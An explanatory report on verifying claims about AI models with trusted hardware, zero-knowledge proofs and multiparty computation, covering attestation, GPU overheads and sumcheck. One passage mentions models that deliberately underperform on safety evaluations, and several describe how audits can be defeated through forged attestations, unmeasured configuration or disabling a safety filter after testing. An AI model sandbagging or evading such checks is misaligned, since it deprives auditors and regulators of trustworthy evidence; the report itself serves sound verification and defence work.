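# Trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation as ways to verify claims about AI models

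## The claims to be proved and what each approach asks you to trust

Verifying a claim about an AI model means giving an outsider evidence for a statement they cannot check directly. Developers keep a model's weights secret (the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model). Customers and regulators see only its inputs and outputs, and the computing often happens on someone else's machines, so a company can cheat without being noticed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives examples: a provider may serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, a company that adapts a model to a customer's data may skip some of it, and a developer may leave out a privacy step that it declared.

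Trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation offer evidence against such cheating while keeping the weights secret. They differ enormously in how much computation they need and in the trust they still require. A proof that takes little computation is worth little to someone who distrusts the company behind it.

### A laboratory, an auditor and a cloud company

A laboratory has a model with secret weights. An auditor has 500 secret test questions, written to find out whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A cloud company owns the machines that will run the test. A regulator, who takes no part in the test, will want to know the score afterwards.

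The laboratory will not hand over the weights, because a copy works as well as the original. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) compares AI with nuclear materials and describes a model as essentially a collection of numbers that anyone can duplicate or carry across a border. The auditor will not hand over the test questions, because a laboratory that knew them could train the model to pass. Both are wary of the cloud company, whose administrators can ordinarily read the memory of the machines they run.

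The case is fairly realistic. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system for nearly the same situation, in which providers do not share weights, auditors show their code and data only to regulators, and nobody trusts the rented machines.

### What there is to prove

"The model is safe" is far too vague to prove. The people in the example might want evidence for any of these narrower claims:

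- *This model gave this output.* A customer pays for answers from the laboratory's largest model and wants to know that a cheaper one did not write them. In symbols, the laboratory claims that $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the customer's input, $\theta$ the weights, $f_\theta$ the model with those weights, and $y$ the answer.
- *This model was trained in this way.* The laboratory declares that it trained on a particular data set with particular settings, and that the weights it now uses came out of that run.
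- *This model scored this much.* The model answered 60 of the auditor's 500 questions correctly, under a marking rule that both sides had agreed.
- *These weights never left this place.* The cloud company assures the laboratory that no copy exists outside one group of machines.
- *Nothing else was run.* The laboratory tells an inspector that a data centre with 10,000 chips does nothing except serve three listed models.

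*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) organises its whole field around claims about outputs, training runs and scores. These claims concern a computation that took place, so whoever ran it can produce evidence along the way. The claims that no weights leaked and that nothing else ran are harder to prove, because they concern things that did not happen. Stealing a copy of the weights leaves the original file unchanged. Even a flawless record of one job does not rule out an undeclared job on the same machine. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second, isolated virtual machine with a different model beside the one the auditor is checking. Evidence that something did not happen has to cover whole machines and buildings, which a proof about a single computation cannot do.

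### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity is the assurance that a computation was carried out as claimed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the equation Output = Program(Input). The verifier, the party that checks the evidence, wants to know that the equation holds. Confidentiality is the assurance that named parties learn nothing about protected data beyond the agreed output.

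Integrity is possible without confidentiality. If the laboratory published its weights and the auditor published the questions, anyone with enough chips could repeat the test. Confidentiality is harder to have without integrity. Allen and colleagues imagine a patient who sends a medical question over a perfectly private channel to a program that forwards everything to an insurance company. So the auditor has to know what software will receive the questions before sending them, and that is a matter of integrity.

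A secrecy requirement also has to specify who the information is hidden from. The weights must stay hidden from the auditor, the cloud company and the regulator, but not from the laboratory. The auditor's questions must stay hidden from the laboratory and the cloud company, though perhaps the regulator may see them. In the basic design that Peng and colleagues describe for proving a test score, the weights are private but the test set is public, so the laboratory's secrets are protected and the auditor's are not.

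The approaches also differ in whom they can convince. Xia and colleagues stress that anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, typically within milliseconds to seconds. The regulator could do so a year later without having met the laboratory. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which compares methods of auditing AI software, notes that secure multiparty computation requires both the prover (the party making the claim) and the verifier to take part while the computation runs. According to Allen and colleagues, it produces no proof that an external party could check later. An auditor who took part may be satisfied, but the regulator has to trust the auditor's report.

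### Hashes and commitments

All of these claims refer to "this model", so somebody has to specify which model that is without revealing it. They can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. A tiny change in the file gives a completely different number. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 value.

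Suppose the laboratory's model has just three weights, 3, 1 and 4. In March the laboratory hashes them and publishes the result. In June a court orders it to reveal the weights, hashes what it receives and compares the result with the published value. If the laboratory had substituted 4, 1 and 3, the two values would not match. Cryptographers call the published value a commitment. It fixes the data without revealing them, so nobody can change them later unnoticed.

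There are two ways to get this wrong, and the toy model is small enough to show both. If every weight is a single digit, only 1,000 models are possible, and a curious outsider can hash them all and see which one matches. The laboratory therefore hashes the weights together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it has to open the commitment. (Real models have far too many possible weights for this kind of search, but the answer key to a short yes-or-no test does not.)

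The other mistake is in what gets hashed. Suppose the laboratory sorts its weights by size before hashing them, to hide how they are arranged. Then 3, 1, 4 and 4, 1, 3 both become 1, 3, 4 and share one commitment, although a model that multiplies its first input by its first weight would behave differently in the two cases. Gloria Z warns that a scheme that doesn't fix the order of the values, or that takes the hash too early in loading, can give two very different models the same hash even if the hash function has no flaw.

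Even a well-made commitment does not prove that the committed model is the one in use. The laboratory can commit to its large model in March and serve a small one in April, and the published value will still be valid. The customer cannot detect the switch by hashing the weights, because the customer never sees them. Querying the service does not settle the question either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for checking proprietary AI services, notes that red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, cover only known threat patterns and cannot verify that the provider serves the right model.

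The commitment must still be linked to a particular computation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the laboratory proves that it knows weights $\theta$ that hash to the published value $c$, and that the same weights turn input $x$ into output $y$. With trusted hardware, software inside the protected part of the chip can hash the weights as they arrive. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, that software stops if the hash differs from the one on record for the audited model.

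### Three ways to supply the link

Trusted hardware means a chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part that isolates and encrypts a running program so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The laboratory and the auditor each send encrypted data into a TEE on the cloud company's machine, the test runs there, and only the score comes out. They rely on an attestation, a report on the loaded software signed with a key that the chip vendor certifies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, explains that without attestation an attacker could run the work unencrypted and claim otherwise, or run another program altogether. Allen and colleagues put the overhead of running a Llama model with 8 billion weights in a TEE below 7 per cent, and the overhead of the two cryptographic approaches several orders of magnitude higher. But everyone has to trust the vendor.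 In the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, the vendor was Amazon's cloud business, which also ran the machines, so a laboratory that distrusted its cloud company would have gained little.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The laboratory runs its model, then does a great deal of further computing to produce a short proof that the output is right. The guarantee rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time, so it doesn't require trusting a vendor. However, Allen and colleagues note that the prover must hold all the secret data unencrypted, which is a problem in the running case. If the laboratory makes the proof, it sees the auditor's questions, and if the cloud company makes it, the cloud company sees both the questions and the weights. The approach therefore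 suits claims where one party already holds all the secret data.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them sees in full. The laboratory might split its weights, and the auditor its questions, between two separately owned servers. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on private computation with two servers, explains that such protocols set a number $t$ so that any $t$ servers together learn nothing, while $t+1$ can rebuild the data. With two servers, $t$ is 1, so the pair could recover everything by pooling what they hold. The laboratory and the auditor must therefore trust them not to do so, an assumption called non-collusion. The laboratory and the auditor could also run the protocol directly with each other. Neither would then have a reason to pool data, because that would reveal its own secret, but one of them might depart from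 the protocol in order to cheat.

### Misplaced trust

| Approach | Whom or what one trusts | What breaks if the trust is misplaced | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip vendor, its keys, and whoever guards the machines | False claims pass with forged attestations; an intruder may read the weights and questions | Probably not, since a forged report can pass the same checks as a real one |
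| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hard mathematical problems and correct proving software | A prover gets false statements accepted; faulty software may also leak data | Not from the proof itself; someone would have to discover the flaw |
| Secure multiparty computation | Enough of the parties to keep their data apart | Colluding parties rebuild the weights and questions | Usually not, since they can pool their data outside the protocol |

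Gloria Z explains that, with trusted hardware, anyone who holds a chip's key or can certify a new key could in principle sign a valid report about any software without possessing the chip. Allen and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer working with a spy agency might be able to add a fake TEE to a network undetected, though this would not by itself let them read what is already running inside a genuine one.

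Trusted hardware also requires trusting whoever can open the server cabinet, which in the running case is the cloud company. After researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended an attack on the wiring between processor and memory to newer server chips, Intel (2025) repeated that it regards physical attacks of this type as out of scope.

Collusion in MPC is just as hard to detect. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) write that leaking information is "often impossible to detect", whereas participants in the protocols that keep a blockchain's shared record consistent can detect active misbehaviour by others and punish it. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) add that honesty is hard to ensure when participants stand to make money by colluding. Both groups propose ways to expose colluders. Kelkar and colleagues let a colluder submit a proof against the others, while Bormet and colleagues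 make the illegal rebuilding of a secret generate evidence that someone took part. Bormet and colleagues' method fails if a large enough coalition of parties trust one another. Collusion that leaks secrets need not compromise the result, however. *Silent Guardians* describes a common safeguard in which all the servers jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof, so that they cannot alter the output undetected even if they all collude.

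Unlike the other two approaches, zero-knowledge proofs involve no vendor to coerce and no set of servers to bribe. An attacker would need a mathematical breakthrough or a bug, and a bug seems more likely. One possible bug is a mistake in how the claim is encoded. According to Xia and colleagues, a valid proof certifies the relation that the designers encoded. If they encoded the wrong one, a valid proof does not establish the intended claim.

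Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each reader can decide whose attestation to believe. This strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, because several TEEs now hold the weights and the audit questions, and breaking any one of them leaks both.

### A true score on a poor test

Even if everything works and nobody cheats, the regulator learns only that the committed model answered 60 of 500 committed questions correctly, not whether it behaves well. Allen and colleagues distinguish the worry that a program did not run as claimed from the worry that it does not reflect what people wanted from it. These techniques address only the first. Similarly, a commitment can fix the data set that the laboratory used for training, but it cannot show that a file labelled "licensed" contains only licensed text.

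The test may also be a poor one. A proof of the score is equally valid if the questions are too easy or miss the dangerous subject altogether. The tested model may also differ from the deployed one in a way that is disclosed but whose effects nobody has considered. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit the hardware, and their design allows a provider to audit a compressed version and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. On a standard test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent inside the TEE and the uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on an ordinary graphics chip. They attribute the gap to precision and to how much text the model could take in at once. The attestation can establish where the compressed model came from, but people still have to judge whether its score is a fair guide to the full model.

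Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. If the laboratory's model recognised the auditor's questions as a test and held back, the regulator would have sound proof that it scored 60 out of 500, but that score would understate what the model can do.

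## Trusted hardware and the chip vendor's signature

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already serve language models to the public from trusted execution environments, according to Gloria Z. WhatsApp's system is a good one to study because Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the design at length and two security firms have audited it.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. A model that summarises unread messages has to read them too, and phones are not powerful enough to run it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, therefore runs the model on its own servers, inside TEEs that combine AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs (graphics chips, which do most of a language model's arithmetic). Meta is the prover, and the user's phone is the verifier. Before the phone sends any messages, it must check that the server is a genuine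 TEE running software that Meta has put on record.

### One attested request

Each AMD server processor contains a small security processor with a unique secret fused into it at the factory. The security processor combines this secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) to make a signing key, so a firmware update changes the key. The firmware is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

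Meta's server then starts a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up options and a small initial set of files. The result is the measurement, $m$. The measurement covers the remaining software indirectly. The initial files contain the expected hash of the main file system, which includes a program that checks the application and the model before loading them. Someone who changes one byte of the main file system must also change the expected hash in the initial files, which changes $m$.

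The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips. The software Meta uses to manage the server never receives the keys, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only encrypted data. The encryption also depends on each block's location in memory, which stops an attacker from moving blocks around. Gloria Z notes that the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.

Now the phone connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. A program inside the virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting, and assembles a bundle of supporting evidence that includes the nonce. It then asks the security processor for a signed report:

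$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\ v,\ H(pk),\ H(b)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the chip's signing key, $m$ the measurement, $v$ the firmware versions and security settings, $pk$ the new public key, $b$ the bundle with the nonce, and $H$ a hash function. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the phone sent its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The hash of $pk$ ties the report to this connection. Without it, Meta could forward a genuine report from a TEE and send its own key alongside it.

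The phone checks the signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, which certifies the key of this particular chip. The root key is built into the WhatsApp app. The phone also compares $v$ with the oldest firmware it will accept, and checks that the software's hashes appear in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta describes the log as a simple one and not a cryptographic ledger, so the phone relies on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. The phone encrypts and sends its messages only if every check succeeds.

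The phone has confirmed that an AMD chip measured software whose hashes Meta had put on record, where researchers can look for problems. This doesn't show that the software is good. The laboratory and the auditor would each make similar checks against values agreed beforehand, and the laboratory would release the key to its encrypted weights only after these checks.

### From one processor to eight GPUs, and to a rack

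AMD's measurement does not cover the GPU, which is a separate device from another vendor. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and shuts down if they do not match. If they match, the processor and GPU encrypt everything that passes between them. According to ACM Queue, an H100 in confidential mode also blocks the processor and neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected part of its memory.

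Meta points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, but argues that the chip's tight packaging and the memory's speed make it hard to tap. The links between H100s are also unencrypted, which matters because large models need several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's earlier multi-GPU mode put eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA left the links between them unencrypted to improve performance.

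The Blackwell generation closed that gap. NVIDIA supports encrypted links between up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, so eight hold about 1,460 GB. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight. Eight GPUs can therefore serve at least the smaller frontier models, but training one takes thousands of chips.

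Using more than eight GPUs means connecting several machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that in confidential mode a GPU can no longer exchange data directly with a network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU on the way out and again on the way in. They did not measure how much time this adds. An emerging standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines should remove this extra step once hardware and drivers support it.

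NVIDIA's other answer is to protect a larger unit. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them form a single protected domain. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported in June 2026 that the system was in full production. That same month, the programme for CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, announced a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. NVIDIA says the rack runs at nearly the speed of unencrypted computing, but Asad and Grunseid's tests covered at most eight GPUs.

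### The cost in speed

NVIDIA claims that confidential inference on Blackwell reaches up to 98 per cent of normal speed. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, at seven levels of load and two prompt lengths. Only two of the fourteen combinations reached 98 per cent, but even the largest loss of speed was modest, at 7.5 per cent.

Asad and Grunseid got similar results for a well-configured system. They work for a firm called Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably not disinterested. Their paper is useful mainly because it explains where the time goes. The GPU's arithmetic runs at practically full speed. However, every time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work, the instruction has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. If a model needs $N$ such instructions to produce its next token (a word or part of a word), then

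$$\text{added time per token} \approx N \times 12\ \text{microseconds}.$$

With a batch of eight requests on one B200, a model with 9 billion weights took 4.51 milliseconds per step in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds, which correspond to about 185 instructions, cut the speed by a third. The delay doesn't grow with the batch, so it matters less when the GPU handles more requests at once. Software can also record a sequence of instructions and submit them together, which reduced the slowdown in a synthetic test from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

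The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34 to 39 per cent loss of throughput for an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. With patches, the loss was about 1 per cent in most tests of a different, 72-billion-weight model. These results are not a direct before-and-after comparison, but the patches also brought the time per token on a single GPU back to normal.

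Encrypting the links between GPUs takes up roughly 10 to 18 per cent of their bandwidth, and no patch removes this overhead. GPUs exchange a great deal of data while reading a prompt and much less while writing the answer, so requests with short answers slow down the most. The auditor's 500 questions might well be of this kind, but a somewhat longer run would not matter for a test of that size.

Measurements on the older H100 show larger losses. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, calculated as a share of the confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. In confidential mode, the larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 in normal mode, so an operator who plans capacity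 from tests at low load may run short. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses below 10 per cent on a similar GPU, shrinking as batches and prompts grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

Confidential computing slows a server most when the server keeps switching models, because each swap sends a full set of weights through the encrypted channel between processor and GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped several models in and out of one H100 and got 45 to 70 per cent more throughput in normal mode than in confidential mode.

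| Measured by | Model and hardware | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, HGX B300 | 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), eight B200s | 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, unpatched software | 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
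| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Llama 2 7B, one H100 NVL | various batch sizes | under 10% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several models in turn, one H100 | batches, with model swapping | 31–41% |

Trusted hardware slows training more than well-configured inference, because the GPUs exchange data constantly during training. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer on eight B200s for two models with just over 40 billion weights. The increase was 24 per cent in a lower-precision number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchange of data.

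None of these figures include the time attestation takes at start-up, which Asad and Grunseid left out. That time is probably minor for a service that runs for days. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event that does not delay individual requests. *EnclaveX*, which adds an attestation layer to a confidential virtual machine, reports no further slowdown of inference.

### What the signature covers

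A valid signature establishes which software the chip measured. If something outside the measurement can change how that software behaves, the signature stays valid but does not guarantee the behavior.

WhatsApp's system had this problem before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security firm's review, lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in these files to load extra code, such as code that copied every message to another server. The phone would still have received the correct measurement and a valid signature.

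Another issue was that the measurement left out the tables, supplied by the server's operator, that describe a computer's devices to its operating system. False entries could have given an imaginary device access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain, and a custom start-up program verifies the tables.

Some of the checks that WhatsApp's phones now make were also missing or faulty at the time of the audit. The system accepted the chip's own report of its firmware version, which compromised firmware could falsify. It now takes the version from the certificate, which AMD signs. The system also used no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely, from a server anywhere. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Trail of Bits found that the system at first made no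 security checks on the NVIDIA GPUs.

For the settings and the device tables, the AMD chip would have signed an accurate report about the part of the system it measured. Trail of Bits regards such problems as gaps in implementation rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other systems to repeat them. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. This can be read as a success for auditing, but it is also a little worrying that a company with Meta's resources needed outsiders to find eight serious issues, since a smaller developer may not pay for twelve weeks of expert review.

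The same gap could undermine a safety test. If the laboratory's software reads the setting that switches a safety filter on or off after the measurement is taken, the laboratory could take the test with the filter on and serve customers with it off, and both machines would produce the same measurement. Gloria Z argues that the measurement has to include every setting that affects a model's behaviour. She adds that a correct measurement at launch does not guarantee correct behaviour later, because an attacker who takes over the running operating system can alter programs that were intact at startup. Tinfoil deals with part of this by including its configuration file in the measurement and first running a small program that enforces the file's requirements and checks the GPUs.

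Even a complete measurement is only a number, and to find out what it stands for, an outsider needs the human-readable source code and a way to confirm that this code produces the measured program. The outsider can rebuild the program and compare hashes, but the hashes often differ for innocent reasons. If the build process writes the current time into the program, for instance, two builds from identical code get completely different hashes, and the outsider can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a harmless timestamp or a hidden back door. A reproducible build avoids this by keeping every tool and input the same, so that anyone who repeats it gets the same file, bit for bit.

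Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not the norm. Developers commonly have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a statement about its origin, which adds one more company to trust. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them.

Meta lets researchers obtain its programs, but not its models or the standing instructions it gives them. The log contains hashes of both, so a researcher can tell when Meta replaces a model, but not what the new model does. This may be acceptable for WhatsApp, because the main promise is that messages stay secret, and that depends mostly on the programs. But a safety test is meant to assess the model, so the hash has to be combined with a test of the model itself.

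### A leaked key or a dishonest vendor

Every check the phone makes on the hardware depends on keys that AMD controls. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets one party run a chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. Here, Meta runs the chip, AMD secures it, and the user controls the messages. This protects the user from Meta only while Meta cannot access the keys, and it does not protect the user from a dishonest AMD.

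Suppose someone obtains the signing key of one AMD processor. They can then forge a report on an ordinary computer without running the approved software. They write a report that contains the software's measurement, the phone's nonce and a public key of their own, and sign it with the stolen key. The nonce is fresh, the measurement is on record and the certificates lead back to AMD, so the phone accepts the report and encrypts its messages with the forger's public key.

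In the running example, the damage depends on who has the key. A cloud company with a stolen key could persuade the laboratory to send its weights to an unprotected machine, and a laboratory with one could give the auditor an attested score from a test that never took place.

A leaked signing key also casts doubt on older attestations. A regulator looking at a year-old attestation cannot tell from the signature whether the chip produced it at the time or someone forged it last week. A copy added to a public log before the leak would show that the attestation predates the leak, which is a good reason to log attestations even when nobody expects to need them.

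The theft of a single chip's key does limited damage, but someone who controls the vendor's signing keys can certify any number of chips that do not exist. A verifier can defend against this by accepting only chips on a fixed list. heise online reports that WhatsApp's system at first had no such list, so any compromised AMD processor could have impersonated it. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines. Even with such a list, a vendor that secretly kept copies of the secrets fused into its chips could sign as any chip on it.

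Nobody has shown that a vendor did this, but people with physical access can steal keys. The TEE.fail attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems with inexpensive equipment, SC Media reports. It also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, because their attestation relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine and fails when the processor's protection fails, according to SecurityWeek.

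AMD and Intel both consider such attacks out of scope, and neither plans a fix. Their TEEs mainly protect against an administrator who controls the software, not one who has time alone with the hardware. Meta notes that AMD also excludes certain side-channel attacks, in which a program on the same machine infers secrets from traces such as the use of shared memory caches. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes flaws in the protected application and operators who stop the work. A cloud company can therefore end the auditor's test at any time, although it cannot read the questions.

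Outsiders would struggle to identify other possible flaws because vendors keep much of the design secret. For example, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered documents and from experiments on the only part with open source code. For some components that experiments couldn't reach, the paper offers reasoned speculation.

### Patches, revocation, guards and a second vendor

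Defenders of trusted hardware can reply that all complex systems have flaws, and that this one has ways to recover from them. This reply is fairly convincing for firmware flaws. An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a verifier can require the patched version and reject all keys from older ones. A thief who stole only the old key then can't use it, but one who obtained the secret fused into the chip might still be able to make the new key.

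Revocation also works quickly once someone knows what to revoke. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software and other items every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so an attacker who holds back the latest list should gain no more than a day. But a copied key is hard to detect, because the thief has no reason to announce the theft and the chip continues to work as before.

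Patches do not help against physical attacks that vendors have declined to address, so the machines have to be guarded. Gloria Z mentions cameras and locked cages, and a list of authorised chips can limit trust to machines in guarded buildings. Guarding is a sensible defence against a rogue technician but a weaker one against the company that employs the guards. WhatsApp has this problem, because Meta looks after the machines that are supposed to keep Meta out. According to heise online, both audits concluded that the system's security rests on assumptions of trust. A site that neither the laboratory nor the auditor controls, with guards whom both accept, would be better, though states that distrust each other would find it much harder to agree on one.

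The remaining defence, which Schnabl and colleagues suggest, is to require attestations from more than one vendor. The same test might run on an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and the auditor would accept the score only if both attest to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor's attestation independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. Then the chance that a forger can fake both is $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25 per cent. However, the chance that at least one machine leaks the weights and questions is $1 - 0.95^2$, or almost 10 per cent.

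Assuming independence is also optimistic. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so a cloud company with physical access to both machines might well defeat both. Counting the GPU's signature as the second one doesn't help, because NVIDIA's attestation depends on the processor's. A second processor vendor protects better against a vendor that is corrupt or under government pressure than against an operator who can open both machines.

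## Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

Physical access to a server does not help anyone forge a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier checks the arithmetic behind an answer and not a chip's signature. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, but a simple method lets the verifier check them with less computation than running the model would take. The verifier may also have to do this without seeing the model's weights. The method is easiest to follow in the case where nothing is secret.

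### Checking a product without recomputing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to test such a claim without multiplying $A$ by $B$. The verifier picks a random vector, say $r=(3,5)$, and multiplies both sides by it. $Br$ is $(45,61)$, so $A(Br)$ is $(167,379)$. $Cr$ is also $(167,379)$, so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would have been $(167,384)$, and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

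Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes $3n^2$. The test therefore takes more work than the multiplication itself for the toy matrices (12 multiplications instead of 8), but far less for matrices 4,096 numbers wide (about 50 million instead of 69 billion).

A wrong product can pass by luck, but the chance of this is at most $1/N$ if the verifier draws each number in $r$ from $N$ equally likely values, and real systems make $N$ enormous. The verifier must not reveal $r$ until the prover has settled on an answer. A prover who knew that $r$ would be $(3,5)$ could change the bottom row of $C$ from $(43,50)$ to $(48,47)$. Both numbers would be wrong, but multiplying the row by $r$ would still give 379.

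### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have all three matrices. In a language model, $B$ might hold secret weights and $A$ the results of an earlier layer, neither of which the verifier has. The sumcheck protocol, developed around 1990, avoids this problem by reducing a claim about whole matrices to a claim about one number from each.

It starts by replacing each matrix with a formula. Number the rows and columns from 0. Then $a(i,k)=1+2i+k$ gives the entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $k$, and $b(k,j)=5+2k+j$ does the same for $B$. For the product, the formula is $c(i,j)=19+24i+3j+4ij$. These formulas also have values outside the matrices, at row 2 and column 3 for instance, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

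$$c(i,j)=a(i,0)\,b(0,j)+a(i,1)\,b(1,j).$$

The verifier picks a random place, say $i=2$ and $j=3$, and works out that $c(2,3)=100$. The prover now has to show that the two products on the right add up to 100. It sends a polynomial in $k$,

$$g(k)=a(2,k)\,b(k,3)=(5+k)(8+2k)=40+18k+2k^2.$$

The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$, picks another random number, $k=4$, and computes $g(4)=144$. The last step is to confirm that $a(2,4)=9$ and $b(4,3)=16$, whose product is 144.

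Suppose the prover had claimed 51 again. The formula for $C$ would then give 106 at the chosen place. The true $g$ adds up to 100, so the prover would need a different polynomial, such as $43+18k+2k^2$. At $k=4$ this polynomial gives 147, but the correct value is $9\times16=144$. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree in at most two places, so cheating succeeds only if the verifier happens to pick one of them.

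With 4,096 columns instead of two, the prover and verifier process the twelve binary digits of the column number one at a time. The verifier checks twelve short rounds instead of adding 4,096 products, and at the end it again needs one value from each matrix.

The value from $B$ depends on the weights, and the prover supplies it with evidence that it matches the published commitment. The value from $A$ is a claim about the previous layer's output, which is the same type of claim that the process began with. The two parties can therefore repeat the process for each earlier layer until they reach the input. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed this layer-by-layer method for general computations. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a blog post whose title uses their initials, calls it tailor-made for neural networks.

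### A proof of one layer

A language model consists mainly of a stack of similar layers. Each layer multiplies matrices but also performs operations other than addition and multiplication, and all its calculations use fractions. Proof systems instead work with whole numbers, usually the remainders after division by a large prime.

The prover therefore starts by rounding. It might multiply every number by 256 and drop what follows the decimal point, so that a weight of 0.7071 becomes 181 and an input of 3.2 becomes 819. Their product is 148,239, which is too large by a factor of 256, so the prover divides by 256 and gets 579, or about 2.262 in the original units. The exact answer is 2.263. The proof must also cover this division, so the prover shows that $148{,}239=579\times256+15$ and that the remainder is smaller than 256, since otherwise it could choose any result.

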